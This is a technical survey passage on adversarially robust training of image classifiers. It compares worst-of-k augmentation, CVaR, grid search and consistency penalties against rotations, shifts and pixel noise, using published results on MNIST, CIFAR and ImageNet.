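In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) instead choose a tolerance, say 5%, and use the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most that fraction of the settings. For the dog, this level is 0.1, because the bad region fills only 1% of Δ, which is within the tolerance. This level is difficult to minimize directly, so they minimize CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound.

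Their algorithm keeps a threshold for each image. In each round, it draws M random perturbations, raises the threshold if more than the tolerated fraction of losses exceed it, and lowers it otherwise. After T rounds, it updates the network on the amounts by which the losses exceed the threshold. With a 10% tolerance and M = 100, around ten versions would contribute to each update, so the estimate of the tail is much less noisy than with a single maximum. The method also takes far more computation, since the search runs 100 versions in each of the T rounds and the update needs a backward pass for each version above the threshold.

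Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a norm of the loss instead:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L^{\,r}\big]\Big)^{1/r}.$$

This equals the average when r = 1 and approaches the maximum as r grows. A third option is the soft maximum, (1/t)·log 𝔼[e<sup>tL</sup>], which moves from the average to the maximum as t grows. Minimizing it amounts to applying the weighting rule of *Reweighting Augmented Samples* with λ = 1/t. The table compares the objectives on the dog example.

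| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| Highest loss after ignoring the worst 5% of settings | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.14 |
| Expected maximum of 10 draws | 0.47 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.49 |
| Soft maximum, t = 1 | 0.49 |
| Norm, r = 10 | 2.52 |
| Expected maximum of 100 draws | 2.57 |
| True maximum | 4.00 |

A rare high loss can raise the norm sharply, which also makes the norm hard to estimate from random draws. Rice and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, small changes of scale and crops of up to 4 pixels. With 500 random draws per image and r = 1,000, the estimate for an ordinarily trained network averaged 3.87. At such a large r, the estimate is within 1% of the highest loss among the draws, so that loss averaged about 3.9. A random walk that favoured high-loss settings gave 5.6. For a network trained with random augmentation, random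 draws gave 1.3 and the random walk gave 2.0.

Even with 500 draws, random sampling reached only about two thirds of the highest loss found. The walk was guided, but it also tried more settings, roughly 10,000, because it took 20 steps before each of its 500 samples. Still, the highest loss among ten random draws is on average lower than among 500, so the result gives some idea of how far a worst-of-10 search can fall short when the transformation has five parameters.

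Whether missing rare settings is a fault depends on the use. Robey and colleagues argued in 2022 that it makes sense to tolerate a few rare events because they account for much of the accuracy that worst-case training gives up. This seems reasonable if the angle varies from picture to picture and different images fail at different angles. It is less reassuring if many images fail at the same angle, because a camera mounted at that angle would keep producing errors. The rarity of an angle also gives no protection against an attacker who can choose it.

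Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) move further towards the average in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They search for high-loss perturbations, then give those with the highest losses less weight, in proportion to e<sup>−cL</sup>, to keep the network from concentrating on extreme cases. Their sampling favours high losses by the factor e<sup>cL</sup>, so the two factors cancel. With enough samples, the update is the gradient of the average loss over the noise, which random augmentation also minimises. With the few samples used in practice, the cancellation is only approximate. They report consistent gains in the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction correct. That aim differs from staying correct at every point of a grid, and it justifies giving high losses less weight rather than more.

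### Small perturbations and the gradient penalty

For very small changes, Gong and colleagues worked out what the maximum adds to the loss on the unaltered image. They add Gaussian noise z to the pixels, with standard deviation σ in each, and assume that the loss is twice differentiable. Close to the image, the loss is nearly linear:

$$L(x+z) = L(x) + g\cdot z + O(\sigma^2),$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The term g·z is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖. The highest of k such values has an expected size of a<sub>k</sub>σ‖g‖, where a<sub>k</sub> is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables. It follows that

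$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le k} L(x+z_i)\Big] = L(x) + a_k\,\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert + O(\sigma^2).$$

The constant a<sub>k</sub> is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. It grows in proportion to √(log k), and Gong and colleagues cite a lower bound of 0.23√(log k) and an upper bound of 1.41√(log k). Doubling the draws from ten to twenty strengthens the penalty by about a fifth.

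Minimizing this expression reduces both the loss on the image and its slope in every direction, which pushes the network towards a loss that stays flat around the image. Ordinary augmentation averages the loss over the k versions instead, and in this setting it lacks this kind of smoothing. Each g·z has mean zero, so their average does too, and the first-order term disappears for any k, leaving only terms of order σ².

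The same expansion works for rotations of a degree or two if the angle and shifts replace the pixels, and the penalty is then on the slope of the loss with respect to these parameters. It is of little use for the rotations of 30 degrees in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. The loss on the dog may be flat near 0 degrees and still have a peak at 21, which the gradient at the unaltered image would not show. The CutMix patches in Gong and colleagues' ImageNet experiments are not small perturbations either.

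The penalty also levels off as k grows if the draws come from a bounded set. Suppose the loss rises linearly with the angle, and the angle is uniform between −r and r. The expected maximum loss over k draws then exceeds the loss at angle zero by (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the largest possible increase. This fraction is 82% for ten draws and 90% for twenty, and it approaches 100%. With Gaussian draws, the penalty keeps growing because a Gaussian has no largest value.

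The result for averaging requires draws centred on the unaltered image. Fog does not meet this condition, because a program can only add fog to a clear photograph. If the amount ranges from zero upwards, its mean is above zero, so even random augmentation penalizes the slope of the loss in the direction of more fog.

### Draws accumulate over training

Ten draws are few for a single step, but they add up to about 1,024 per image over the roughly 102 passes of the CIFAR-10 runs with batches of 64. If a bad region for the dog image stays in place and fills 1% of Δ, at least one of these draws will almost certainly hit it. A hit has the highest loss by definition, so the network trains on it. This happens in about ten of the 102 passes, compared with about one under random augmentation.

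Part of this advantage comes from the extra computation. With the same computation, random augmentation could run 4.3 times as long and would train on the region about four times, so worst-of-10 would still be ahead by a factor of 2.2. For very rare regions, this factor approaches 3 as k grows, because a forward pass takes a third of the computation of an ordinary training step.

The 1,024 draws are still not as good as a search with k = 1,024, because the weights change between passes and the bad region may move. Ten updates spread over the whole run may also be too few to correct the error, because the updates in between can undo each one. On the other hand, all images share the same weights. If the network learns to recognise one dog at 21 degrees, it will probably do better on other dogs at that angle, so a region that the search misses on one image may shrink because of hits on others.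 The formula for a single image leaves this out, so it underestimates the benefit of training.

### More parameters, smaller targets

Adding parameters makes the search harder. If a bad region spans a fifth of each parameter's range, it fills 20% of Δ with one parameter, 0.2<sup>3</sup> (0.8%) with three, and 0.2<sup>8</sup> (about one part in 390,000) with eight.

| Parameters | Share of Δ | Hit by 10 draws | Hit by 1,024 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
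|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 34% | over 99.9% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.7% | over 99.9% | 373 |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.3% | 1.2 million |

Rotations and shifts have three parameters, so repeated draws can make up for the weakness of a single search, at least if the region doesn't move much. Repeated draws can't do this with the eight parameters that *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* used for snow and fog, so its search would almost never find a region of this kind.

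Bad regions can also have other shapes. If a classifier fails whenever the fog is thick, and the other seven parameters hardly matter, the region spans a fifth of one axis and the full length of the rest. It fills 20% of Δ, so ten draws hit it 89% of the time. The chance of a hit depends on how many parameters must take particular values together, whereas the size of a grid grows with every parameter, whether or not the parameter matters.

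The CIFAR-10 results of Engstrom and colleagues show that the share of failing settings can even rise when parameters are added. Their ordinarily trained network misclassified 11% of images under random shifts alone, 25% under random rotations alone and 39% under both. After worst-of-10 training, the pattern was closer to the geometric argument. The error rate on a random draw was about 7.6% in all three cases, but the share of images with at least one failing grid point rose from 18% for rotations alone to 31% for both together. The joint grid has 25 times as many points as the rotation grid, so the search over it also had more chances to find an error.

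### Noise in every pixel

Pixel noise is the extreme case. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a total length of about σ√3,072, or 55σ. A perturbation of this length in the direction of the gradient would raise the loss by 55σ‖g‖, as long as the loss stays linear. Nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so by the calculation above, the best of ten random perturbations raises the loss by only 1.54σ‖g‖ on average, less than 3% as much. The best of a thousand reaches about 6%.

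In an experiment by Rice and colleagues on MNIST, training on the worst of 50 random perturbations per image was clearly better than training on their average, but far less effective than training on perturbations found by gradient ascent. The perturbations were noise of up to 0.3 in each pixel. With r = 1, the training loss is the average over the 50, and with r = 1,000 it is almost exactly the maximum. When they attacked the networks with gradient ascent, the loss was 7.4 after training on the average and 3.5 after training on the near-maximum. Guiding the samples by the gradient reduced it to 1.6 with about the same number of sampling steps, and training on perturbations found by gradient ascent reduced it to 0.27.

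Training on the tail has a similar weakness. In the 2022 CIFAR-10 experiments of Robey and colleagues, 88.6% of test images kept the right label under at least 99% of random perturbations after CVaR training, compared with 82.9% for the best competing method. Yet gradient ascent found an error on more than 99% of the images. Their theory helps explain this gap. For a simple problem with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, they prove that a linear classifier loses almost no accuracy by tolerating any fixed fraction of the perturbations, short of all of them, when d is large. The extra error shrinks as 1/√d because a random perturbation hardly moves a point towards the other class, whereas the extra error for full robustness does not shrink. A rotation and shift has only three parameters, so it lacks this protection, and the model has to learn robustness to most settings.

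A later comparison casts some doubt on the gain from CVaR training. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network with several methods and nearly the same noise. Of the images that the network classifies correctly without noise, 98.0% pass the 99% test after adversarial training with gradient ascent, 94.9% after random augmentation and 92.6% after CVaR training. *PRBench* concludes that adversarial training usually makes networks more robust to random noise than methods designed for that purpose.

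This conclusion depends partly on the choice of denominator, because adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 83.8%. Multiplying each method's accuracy on unaltered images by its pass rate gives the share of all test images that pass, which is 82% for adversarial training, 83% for CVaR and 89% for random augmentation. By either measure, CVaR training did worse than a single random draw per image, and it took 61 seconds per epoch instead of 3. This fits the geometry of random perturbations in 3,072 dimensions, where the worst are barely harder than the typical ones. It may not hold for rotations, where the loss varies a great deal between random settings.

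*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) falls between the cases of three and 3,072 parameters, training networks on computer-generated scenes with 13 to 69 parameters for layout, lighting, shape and pose. Its method samples new scenes near those that previously gave high errors, instead of drawing uniformly each time. In a test with 50 million trial scenes, this reduced the highest error by a factor of 3.15 compared with uniform sampling, and by a factor of 2.63 compared with the better of CVaR and the soft maximum, two methods that draw scenes uniformly and give more weight to high losses. Those two methods compared different scenes within a batch, whereas worst-of-k compares versions of the same image, so the factor for worst-of-k could be different. But worst-of-k would have the same difficulty finding a failure confined to a small region of a 13-dimensional space, because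 it can only select from the uniform draws.

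## Rotations and translations: gains from larger k and the distance to grid search

Engstrom and colleagues (2019) used grid search to compare worst-of-10 training with random augmentation. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks (ResNets, a common convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rotations again went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about 10% of the image width (24 pixels on ImageNet). The table gives the grid accuracy over 775 points.

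| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Random augmentation | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Random augmentation, wider range | 96.95% | 61.69% | 33.86% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. Worst-of-10 adds another 10 points, removing a quarter of the failures that remain after augmentation. On MNIST, worst-of-10 removes about a third of the remaining failures, though there are few of them. On ImageNet, augmentation gives almost no improvement, while worst-of-10 adds 20 points.

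The CIFAR-10 comparison uses the same number of updates for each method but not the same amount of computation, so it does not show how well augmentation would do with 4.3 times as many steps.

### Training on a wider range than the test

For the rows marked "wider range", training used rotations of up to 40 degrees and translations of up to 13% of the image width, while the test grid stayed the same. This added 2 points to worst-of-10 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 3 to random augmentation, even though only 42% of the wider draws fall inside the test range.

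One possible explanation is that uniform draws rarely reach the corners of the range, where a large rotation coincides with large shifts in both directions. The share of draws with an angle of at least 25 degrees and both shifts of at least 2.5 pixels is 0.5% with the narrower range and 5.3% with the wider one. The separate tests for rotations and shifts fit this explanation. With worst-of-10 training, widening the range changed accuracy over all shifts from 83.0% to 82.2% and accuracy over all rotations from 81.8% to 82.3%, so the only clear gain was on the grid that combines them.

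On ImageNet, the wider range lowered worst-of-10's accuracy by 2.5 points on the full grid and by about 1.8 points on shifts and rotations alone. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.5 points, so the network seems to have become slightly worse in general. Engstrom and colleagues report one figure per network, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of this size could partly be chance.

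### Why augmentation alone did so little on ImageNet

Random augmentation may have given a weak result on ImageNet because ordinary ImageNet training already includes random crops. The paper doesn't offer this explanation, but its other measurements suggest it. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a network without the crops.

| ImageNet training | Unaltered images | All shifts | All rotations | Full grid |
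|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without crops | 70.8% | 45.2% | 34.2% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 45.7% | 47.3% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 52.8% |

Training with random rotations and shifts lowered the network's accuracy on shifts from 60.4% to 45.7%, almost exactly the figure for the network without crops. The random rotations and shifts seem to have replaced the usual crops rather than supplemented them. If so, the fair baseline for augmentation is 16.5%, and augmentation doubled it.

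Random augmentation also made the network less accurate in general, which hides part of its effect. The grid includes the unaltered image, so dividing grid accuracy by accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correct at every other grid point. This share is 41% after ordinary training, 50% after random augmentation and 69% after worst-of-10.

There is no sign that the worst-of-10 network was trained without the crops. Its accuracy on unaltered images and on shifts is about the same as after ordinary training. It also classifies unaltered images better than randomly transformed ones (76.1% against 73.2%), while the randomly augmented ImageNet network and both kinds of CIFAR-10 network do slightly better on the transformed ones. A harder search would not obviously cause this reversal, but a training recipe that kept the crops might. According to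 the paper, the ImageNet network came from a TensorFlow library, but the paper links to ImageNet code in PyTorch, so the researchers may have used two recipes.

If they did, the 20-point advantage of worst-of-10 on ImageNet combines the effects of ten draws and ordinary crops. In ordinary training, crops raised grid accuracy by 15 points. They may add less when the network also trains on rotations and shifts, so one cannot simply subtract 15 from 20, but the advantage of the ten draws alone could be much smaller than 20 points. CIFAR-10 is a safer guide because crops made a difference of only 1 point there.

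The result also depends on the setting, since random augmentation raised ImageNet grid accuracy from 15.4% to 28.5% when a black canvas prevented cropping.

### Repeated runs on three datasets

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with ResNet-32, which is similar in size to the earlier CIFAR-10 network. They used the same ranges and the same number of grid points, and averaged over five training runs. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes).

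| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.85% | 9.52% | 5.09% |
| Random augmentation | 82.60% | 58.29% | 28.53% |
| Worst-of-10 | 90.35% | 71.17% | 38.21% |
| Worst-of-10 plus the original image | 88.83% | 68.14% | 35.93% |

Worst-of-10 gained 13 points on CIFAR-10, close to the gain of 10 points in the earlier results. The standard errors of the two averages are 0.6 and 0.3 points, so chance can hardly explain the gain. Worst-of-10 removed 45% of the remaining failures on SVHN, 31% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The share is small on CIFAR-100 partly because the networks misclassify about a third of its images even without a transformation.

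In the last row, each update used the original image as well as the hardest version. This lowered grid accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points. In plots for 100 CIFAR-10 images, the failing angles were also more scattered than after training on the hardest version alone. Scattered failures are easier for a coarse grid to miss than a single block of the same total size.

Ordinary training has the least consistent results. It gave 9.5% here and 2.8% in the earlier paper. The earlier paper also lists 8.1%, in a separate test of border fillings, for a network with the same accuracy on unaltered images. The size of the improvement over ordinary training is therefore less reliable than the size of the improvement over random augmentation.

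Yang and colleagues also tested networks designed to be partly invariant to rotation. One of them, G-ResNet44, applies each of its filters in four orientations and in mirror image. Its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.9% with ordinary training and 71.6% when trained with random rotations and shifts. Worst-of-10 training brought the plain ResNet-32 to about the same level on CIFAR-10 and to a higher one on SVHN (90.4% against 84.9%). The comparison did not include specialized networks trained on the worst of ten draws, so the two approaches might still complement each other.

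The replication does not settle whether the results hold on ImageNet. A conference reviewer criticized Yang and colleagues for leaving ImageNet out, because results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 might not carry over to larger datasets.

Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, reports a conflicting result for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where data augmentation did worse than ordinary training. The likely reason is that the augmentation, as the paper describes it, applies random changes before training. The network would then see a few fixed versions of each image instead of a new one every time. Fixed versions cover much less of the range of transformations, so the result is weak evidence about augmentation that draws a new transformation each time.

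### A larger network, and pixel changes at the same time

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, but used a wide ResNet, which has many more filters per layer. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under an exhaustive search was 82.5%, compared with 69% and 71% for the smaller networks. They tested only 1,000 images, so the margin of error is about 2.4 points, and they stopped training early based on a validation set. The difference is still large, and suggests that the choice of network can matter as much as increasing the number of draws from one to ten.

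All of these are convolutional networks from 2019 or earlier. The gains may differ for vision transformers or for models pretrained at large scale.

Tramèr and Boneh mainly asked whether a network can resist rotations and pixel changes at the same time. For the pixel changes on CIFAR-10, they let an attacker alter every colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, using gradient ascent to find the changes. They tried two ways of training against both this attack and the worst of ten rotations and shifts. The "max" strategy trains on whichever of the two altered images has the higher loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on both.

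| CIFAR-10 training | Rotations and shifts | Pixel changes | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes only | 8.9% | 71.0% | 8.7% |
| Worst-of-10 rotations and shifts only | 82.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, avg | 78.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| Both, max | 75.2% | 69.6% | 65.7% |

The last column counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. Worst-of-10 training on rotations and shifts doesn't protect against pixel changes. Joint training protects against both, but lowers accuracy on rotations and shifts by 4 to 7 points. The drop is larger under the max strategy, probably because the pixel attack often produces the higher loss, which leaves fewer updates for rotations. The same could happen in any worst-of-k search that draws from a mixture of transformations, if one kind usually has higher losses than the rest.

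On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found a larger drop in accuracy on rotations and shifts, from 94.6% to 86.4% under the avg strategy and to 85.6% under the max strategy.

They also prove that for a simple artificial problem some conflict is unavoidable. Each input has one feature that indicates the class strongly and many that indicate it weakly. Small changes to every feature can reverse the weak ones, so a classifier that resists such changes must rely on the strong feature. But a shift can move the strong feature to another position and hide it among the weak ones, so a classifier that resists shifts must ignore the positions where it can appear. If there are N such positions, the error averaged over the two attacks is at least

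$$\tfrac12 - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right),$$

which is close to guessing when N is large. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions. The CIFAR-10 networks did far better than this, with an average accuracy of 72 to 73% over the two attacks, so the conflict is much milder in photographs.

Some of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 looks avoidable. Rotated and shifted images have black borders that a program can easily detect, so it could send those images to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on pixel changes. This combination would average 76.8% over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the better of the two jointly trained networks. It would work only as long as black borders identified the rotated and shifted images.

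Resisting each attack separately is also not enough when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh took random rotations and shifts from a reduced range, added pixel changes with a correspondingly reduced limit, and kept the worst result. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained with the max strategy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues had also found that the damage from pixel changes and rotations is roughly additive.

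### From ten draws to twenty

The best data on larger k come from Yang and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks with k = 1, 10 and 20. Their tables compare these values only for training with a consistency penalty, a loss term that penalizes different outputs for an image and its transformed version. The two penalties are KL, which compares the predicted probabilities, and ALP (adversarial logit pairing), which compares the raw scores used to compute them.

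| k | Grid accuracy with KL | Grid accuracy with ALP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.40% | 71.49% |
| 10 | 77.34% | 75.90% |
| 20 | 77.52% | 76.78% |

The paper's table for this comparison gives 73.22% for ALP with one draw, which is almost certainly a copying error. Another of its tables lists 71.49% for ALP and gives 73.22% for a version of the KL method, with the same standard error and the same accuracy on unaltered images. With the corrected figure, the first nine extra draws improve accuracy by 4.4 points instead of 2.7.

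Ten more draws add 0.9 points with ALP and 0.2 with KL. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.31, so the gain with ALP is probably real, while the gain with KL could be zero. The ALP curve is more relevant here because ALP, like worst-of-k training, selects the draw with the highest loss, whereas the KL method selects the draw whose predicted probabilities differ most from the original image's.

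A version of ALP that also trains on the original images shows similar gains from doubling k. Grid accuracy rose from 75.89% to 76.72% on CIFAR-10, from 92.17% to 92.48% on SVHN and from 49.30% to 49.98% on CIFAR-100.

Increasing the number of draws from one to ten raises accuracy by 12.9 points without a penalty, about three times as much as with a penalty. Yang and colleagues plot the unpenalized method at 20 draws but do not list its accuracy in their tables. They describe a large gain up to ten draws and diminishing returns after that. If the gain from ten to 20 draws were the same fraction of the gain from one to ten as it is with the penalties, accuracy without a penalty would reach between 72% and 74% at 20 draws. This is a rough guess, since a penalty may provide some of the benefit that extra draws would otherwise provide.

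Their estimate that 20 draws take about three times as long as ten is harder to accept, because counting the passes gives a factor of only 1.8. With ALP, the update also needs a forward and a backward pass for the original image, which lowers the factor to 1.6.

Slow image preparation could raise the ratio to 2 at most, because doubling the draws can at most double the total time if each draw takes the same time and the rest of the step stays fixed. A factor of three would need another cause, such as search batches too large for the hardware to process efficiently. The figure may also belong to a different comparison, since the count for ALP rises by a factor of 2.7 between one draw and ten. For planning a training run, a factor of 1.6 to 2 seems a better guide.

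### Ten draws and the grid as attacks

Engstrom and colleagues attacked the same trained networks with ten random draws per image and with the 775-point grid, and the comparison shows how much a single ten-draw search misses.

| Network | Failures under ten draws | Failures under the grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 26.7% | 74.0% | 36% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 1.7% | 4.2% | 40% |
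| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 79.9% | 97.2% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 20.1% | 41.1% | 49% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 52.2% | 68.6% | 76% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 49.4% | 67.1% | 74% |

Ten draws are a strong attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but on the network trained with random augmentation they find only about half as many failures as the grid. Even that ratio overstates their strength, because it counts the 10% of images that the network gets wrong without any transformation. Beyond that 10%, ten draws add 10 percentage points of failures and the grid adds 31.

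This augmented CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 90.9% with one random draw per image, 79.9% with the worst of ten, and 58.9% with the worst of the 775 grid points. Each doubling of the number of transformed versions tried per image lowers accuracy by about 3.3 points, both between 1 and 10 and between 10 and 775. The comparison is not exact, since the grid always includes the largest rotations and shifts, which random draws seldom reach. But accuracy shows no sign of levelling off at ten draws, so a worst-of-10 evaluation can make a network look about 20 points more robust than it is.

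The grid, whose points are 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels apart, also misses some failures. Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid, with points about 0.8 degrees and 0.7 pixels apart. It combines ten horizontal shifts, ten vertical shifts and 75 angles, for 7,500 versions of each image.

| Worst-of-10 training | 775 points | 7,500 points |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.75% | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.35% | 68.28% |
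| CIFAR-100 | 38.21% | 36.04% |
| CIFAR-10, with the original image | 68.14% | 65.69% |
| CIFAR-10, with the original image and ALP | 75.89% | 74.58% |

The SVHN and CIFAR-10 figures for 775 points in the first two rows are slightly lower than those in the main results. This may be because, for the main results, the researchers trained with batch sizes of 64 and 128 and reported the better result.

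On CIFAR-10, a finer grid with nearly ten times as many points lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, much less than the 21-point gap between ten random draws and the coarse grid. The three CIFAR-10 training methods also rank in the same order on both grids, so the coarse grid is accurate enough for comparing methods. However, a coarse-grid accuracy of 70% still overstates true worst-case accuracy by at least 2 percentage points.

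### How close worst-of-k comes to training on the grid

Neither Engstrom and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues directly compared a network trained on the worst of ten draws with one trained on the worst of all 775 grid points, because a grid search at every training step would take too long. Barbany Mayor also used the grid only for testing. The gap between the two kinds of training therefore has to be estimated from other results.

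Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran the closest experiment, in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. At each training step, their method tries rotations of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees and trains on the one with the highest loss. It also penalizes the squared difference between the network's raw scores for the original and the rotated image. They report that this made an ordinary network more accurate on rotated images than specialized rotation networks.

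However, such a short list can provide little evidence about the gap. Ten random draws from five angles include the worst one 89% of the time, so worst-of-10 would already be nearly exhaustive. The angles are also 15 degrees apart, so many failures could lie between them.

In another, more informative comparison, Wang and colleagues trained networks with the penalty on only the two ends of each range, such as 0 and 60 degrees. Across six combinations of dataset and transformation, these networks often did better than networks trained with an exhaustive search over the list but no penalty. An exact search is evidently not always the most important part of training, but the comparison changes both the search and the penalty, so it cannot separate their effects.

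The curve flattens as k grows, which suggests that training on the grid would add only a little to training with a penalty. Going from 20 draws to 775 takes a little over five doublings. If each doubling helped as much as the one from 10 to 20, grid accuracy would rise by about 5 points with ALP and 1 point with KL, to between 78% and 82%. These estimates are probably too high, because gains usually shrink as k grows. Some improvement is still possible, since training with a gradient-based search and a related penalty reached 78.9%.

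But accuracy could barely change between 10 and 20 draws and still rise substantially with more. If the remaining failures on an image fill 0.1% of the allowed settings, the chance of hitting them is 1% with ten draws and 2% with twenty, but 54% with 775. This is a realistic concern because Engstrom and colleagues found that most images have only a few failing grid points.

The gap between the attacks probably overstates the gap between the training methods, because training repeats its search on every pass through the data. Some failures on test images also have causes other than a weak search during training. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images but failed on about a third of the test images under attack. They had learned to handle the altered training images without becoming equally robust on new ones. A more thorough search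 in training might help, but more data or a different network might help more.

The evidence suggests a gap of perhaps a few points when training includes a penalty, and a larger gap of unknown size when it does not. An experiment with rotations alone could measure the gap with a moderate amount of computation. A grid of 31 angles takes 34 units of computation per step, 2.6 times as much as worst-of-10. Worst-of-10 training left 18% of CIFAR-10 test images with at least one failing angle, and the experiment would also measure how many of these failures a complete search during training removes.

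## Consistency penalties and voting at the same k

Adding a consistency penalty to the loss in worst-of-k training can produce a more robust network from the same draws. Voting over a trained network's predictions on several randomly transformed versions of each test image can also improve robustness, without further training.

### The penalties

Yang and colleagues tested three main penalties in 2019. Let x<sub>i</sub> = T(x, δ<sub>i</sub>) be the version of image x that the i-th draw produces, z the network's raw scores for the classes, and p the probabilities computed from them. The KL penalty compares probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the squared-distance penalty compares raw scores:

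$$R_{\mathrm{KL}}=\max_{1\le i\le k}\sum_{c}p_c(x_i)\log\frac{p_c(x_i)}{p_c(x)},\qquad R_{\ell_2}=\max_{1\le i\le k}\lVert z(x_i)-z(x)\rVert^2 .$$

ALP uses the same squared distance, but only for the draw i* with the highest classification loss:

$$R_{\mathrm{ALP}}=\lVert z(x_{i^*})-z(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Training minimizes L + λR, where L is the classification loss and λ is the weight of the penalty R. The classification loss can use the original image, the selected draw or both. If it uses only the original, the transformed image affects training only through the penalty, which needs no label.

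Yang and colleagues prove that the penalty would be redundant with unlimited data, a perfect search and a flexible enough network, assuming that each image belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions. If the network's output varies within a set, the worst output determines the loss, so replacing every output with the best one lowers it. The network with the lowest worst-case loss therefore already gives the same output for the whole set. In practice, training has limited data and ten draws, so it falls well short of these conditions, and a penalty can help.

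### Selecting by loss or by penalty

The draw with the highest classification loss does not always have the highest penalty. Suppose the network gives the unaltered dog photograph a probability of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.70 for "cat". One draw lowers "dog" to 0.05 and another raises it to 0.95. Their classification losses are 3.0 and 0.05, so worst-of-k training would keep the first draw. Their KL divergences from the original's output are 0.20 and 0.96, so the KL penalty selects the second draw, even though the network classifies it correctly.

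The two rules mostly agree when the network is confident and correct on the original image, because a large change in the output then usually lowers the probability of the correct class. This may be why the choice of rule made little difference in the experiments. The table gives grid accuracy for ResNet-32 with ten draws.

| Penalty | Draw selected by | CIFAR-10, classification loss on original | CIFAR-10, classification loss on selected draw | SVHN, classification loss on original | SVHN, classification loss on selected draw |
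|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loss | – | 71.17% | – | 90.35% |
| KL | Penalty | 77.34% | 77.47% | 92.27% | 92.71% |
| KL | Loss | 76.15% | – | 91.99% | – |
| Squared distance | Penalty | 75.46% | 77.06% | 92.16% | 92.55% |
| Squared distance (ALP) | Loss | 75.43% | 75.90% | 91.98% | 92.04% |

Selecting by penalty gained between 0 and 1.2 points over selecting by loss. The KL penalty itself gained 6.3 points on CIFAR-10, removing about a fifth of the remaining failures, and 2.4 points on SVHN, removing about a quarter. On CIFAR-100, ALP with both images in the classification loss reached 49.3%, compared with 38.2% for worst-of-10 alone.

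Yang and colleagues suggest that KL does better than squared distance because it is an upper bound on the squared distance between probabilities, which makes it stricter. But their squared-distance penalty compares raw scores, not probabilities, so the bound doesn't apply directly. KL may also do better because adding the same number to every raw score changes the squared distance without changing any probability, so the squared-distance penalty partly restricts differences that don't affect the prediction.

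### One draw with a penalty

For a limited budget, the useful comparison is between one random draw with a penalty and ten draws without one. The table gives computation in forward-pass units, as before, and assumes gradients flow through both the original and the transformed image.

| Training | Units per image | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 3 | 58.29% | 82.60% |
| One draw, KL penalty | 6 | 73.50% | 90.69% |
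| Ten draws | 13 | 71.17% | 90.35% |
| Ten draws, KL penalty | 17 | 77.47% | 92.71% |

One draw with a KL penalty reached 73.50% on CIFAR-10, 2.3 points higher than ten draws without a penalty, and used less than half the computation. (Another of the paper's tables gives 73.40%, which doesn't affect the comparison.) On SVHN the lead was 0.3 points, which is a tie because the standard error of the ten-draw figure alone is 0.27. One draw with the squared-distance penalty also roughly tied with ten unpenalized draws, at 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and 90.5% on SVHN.

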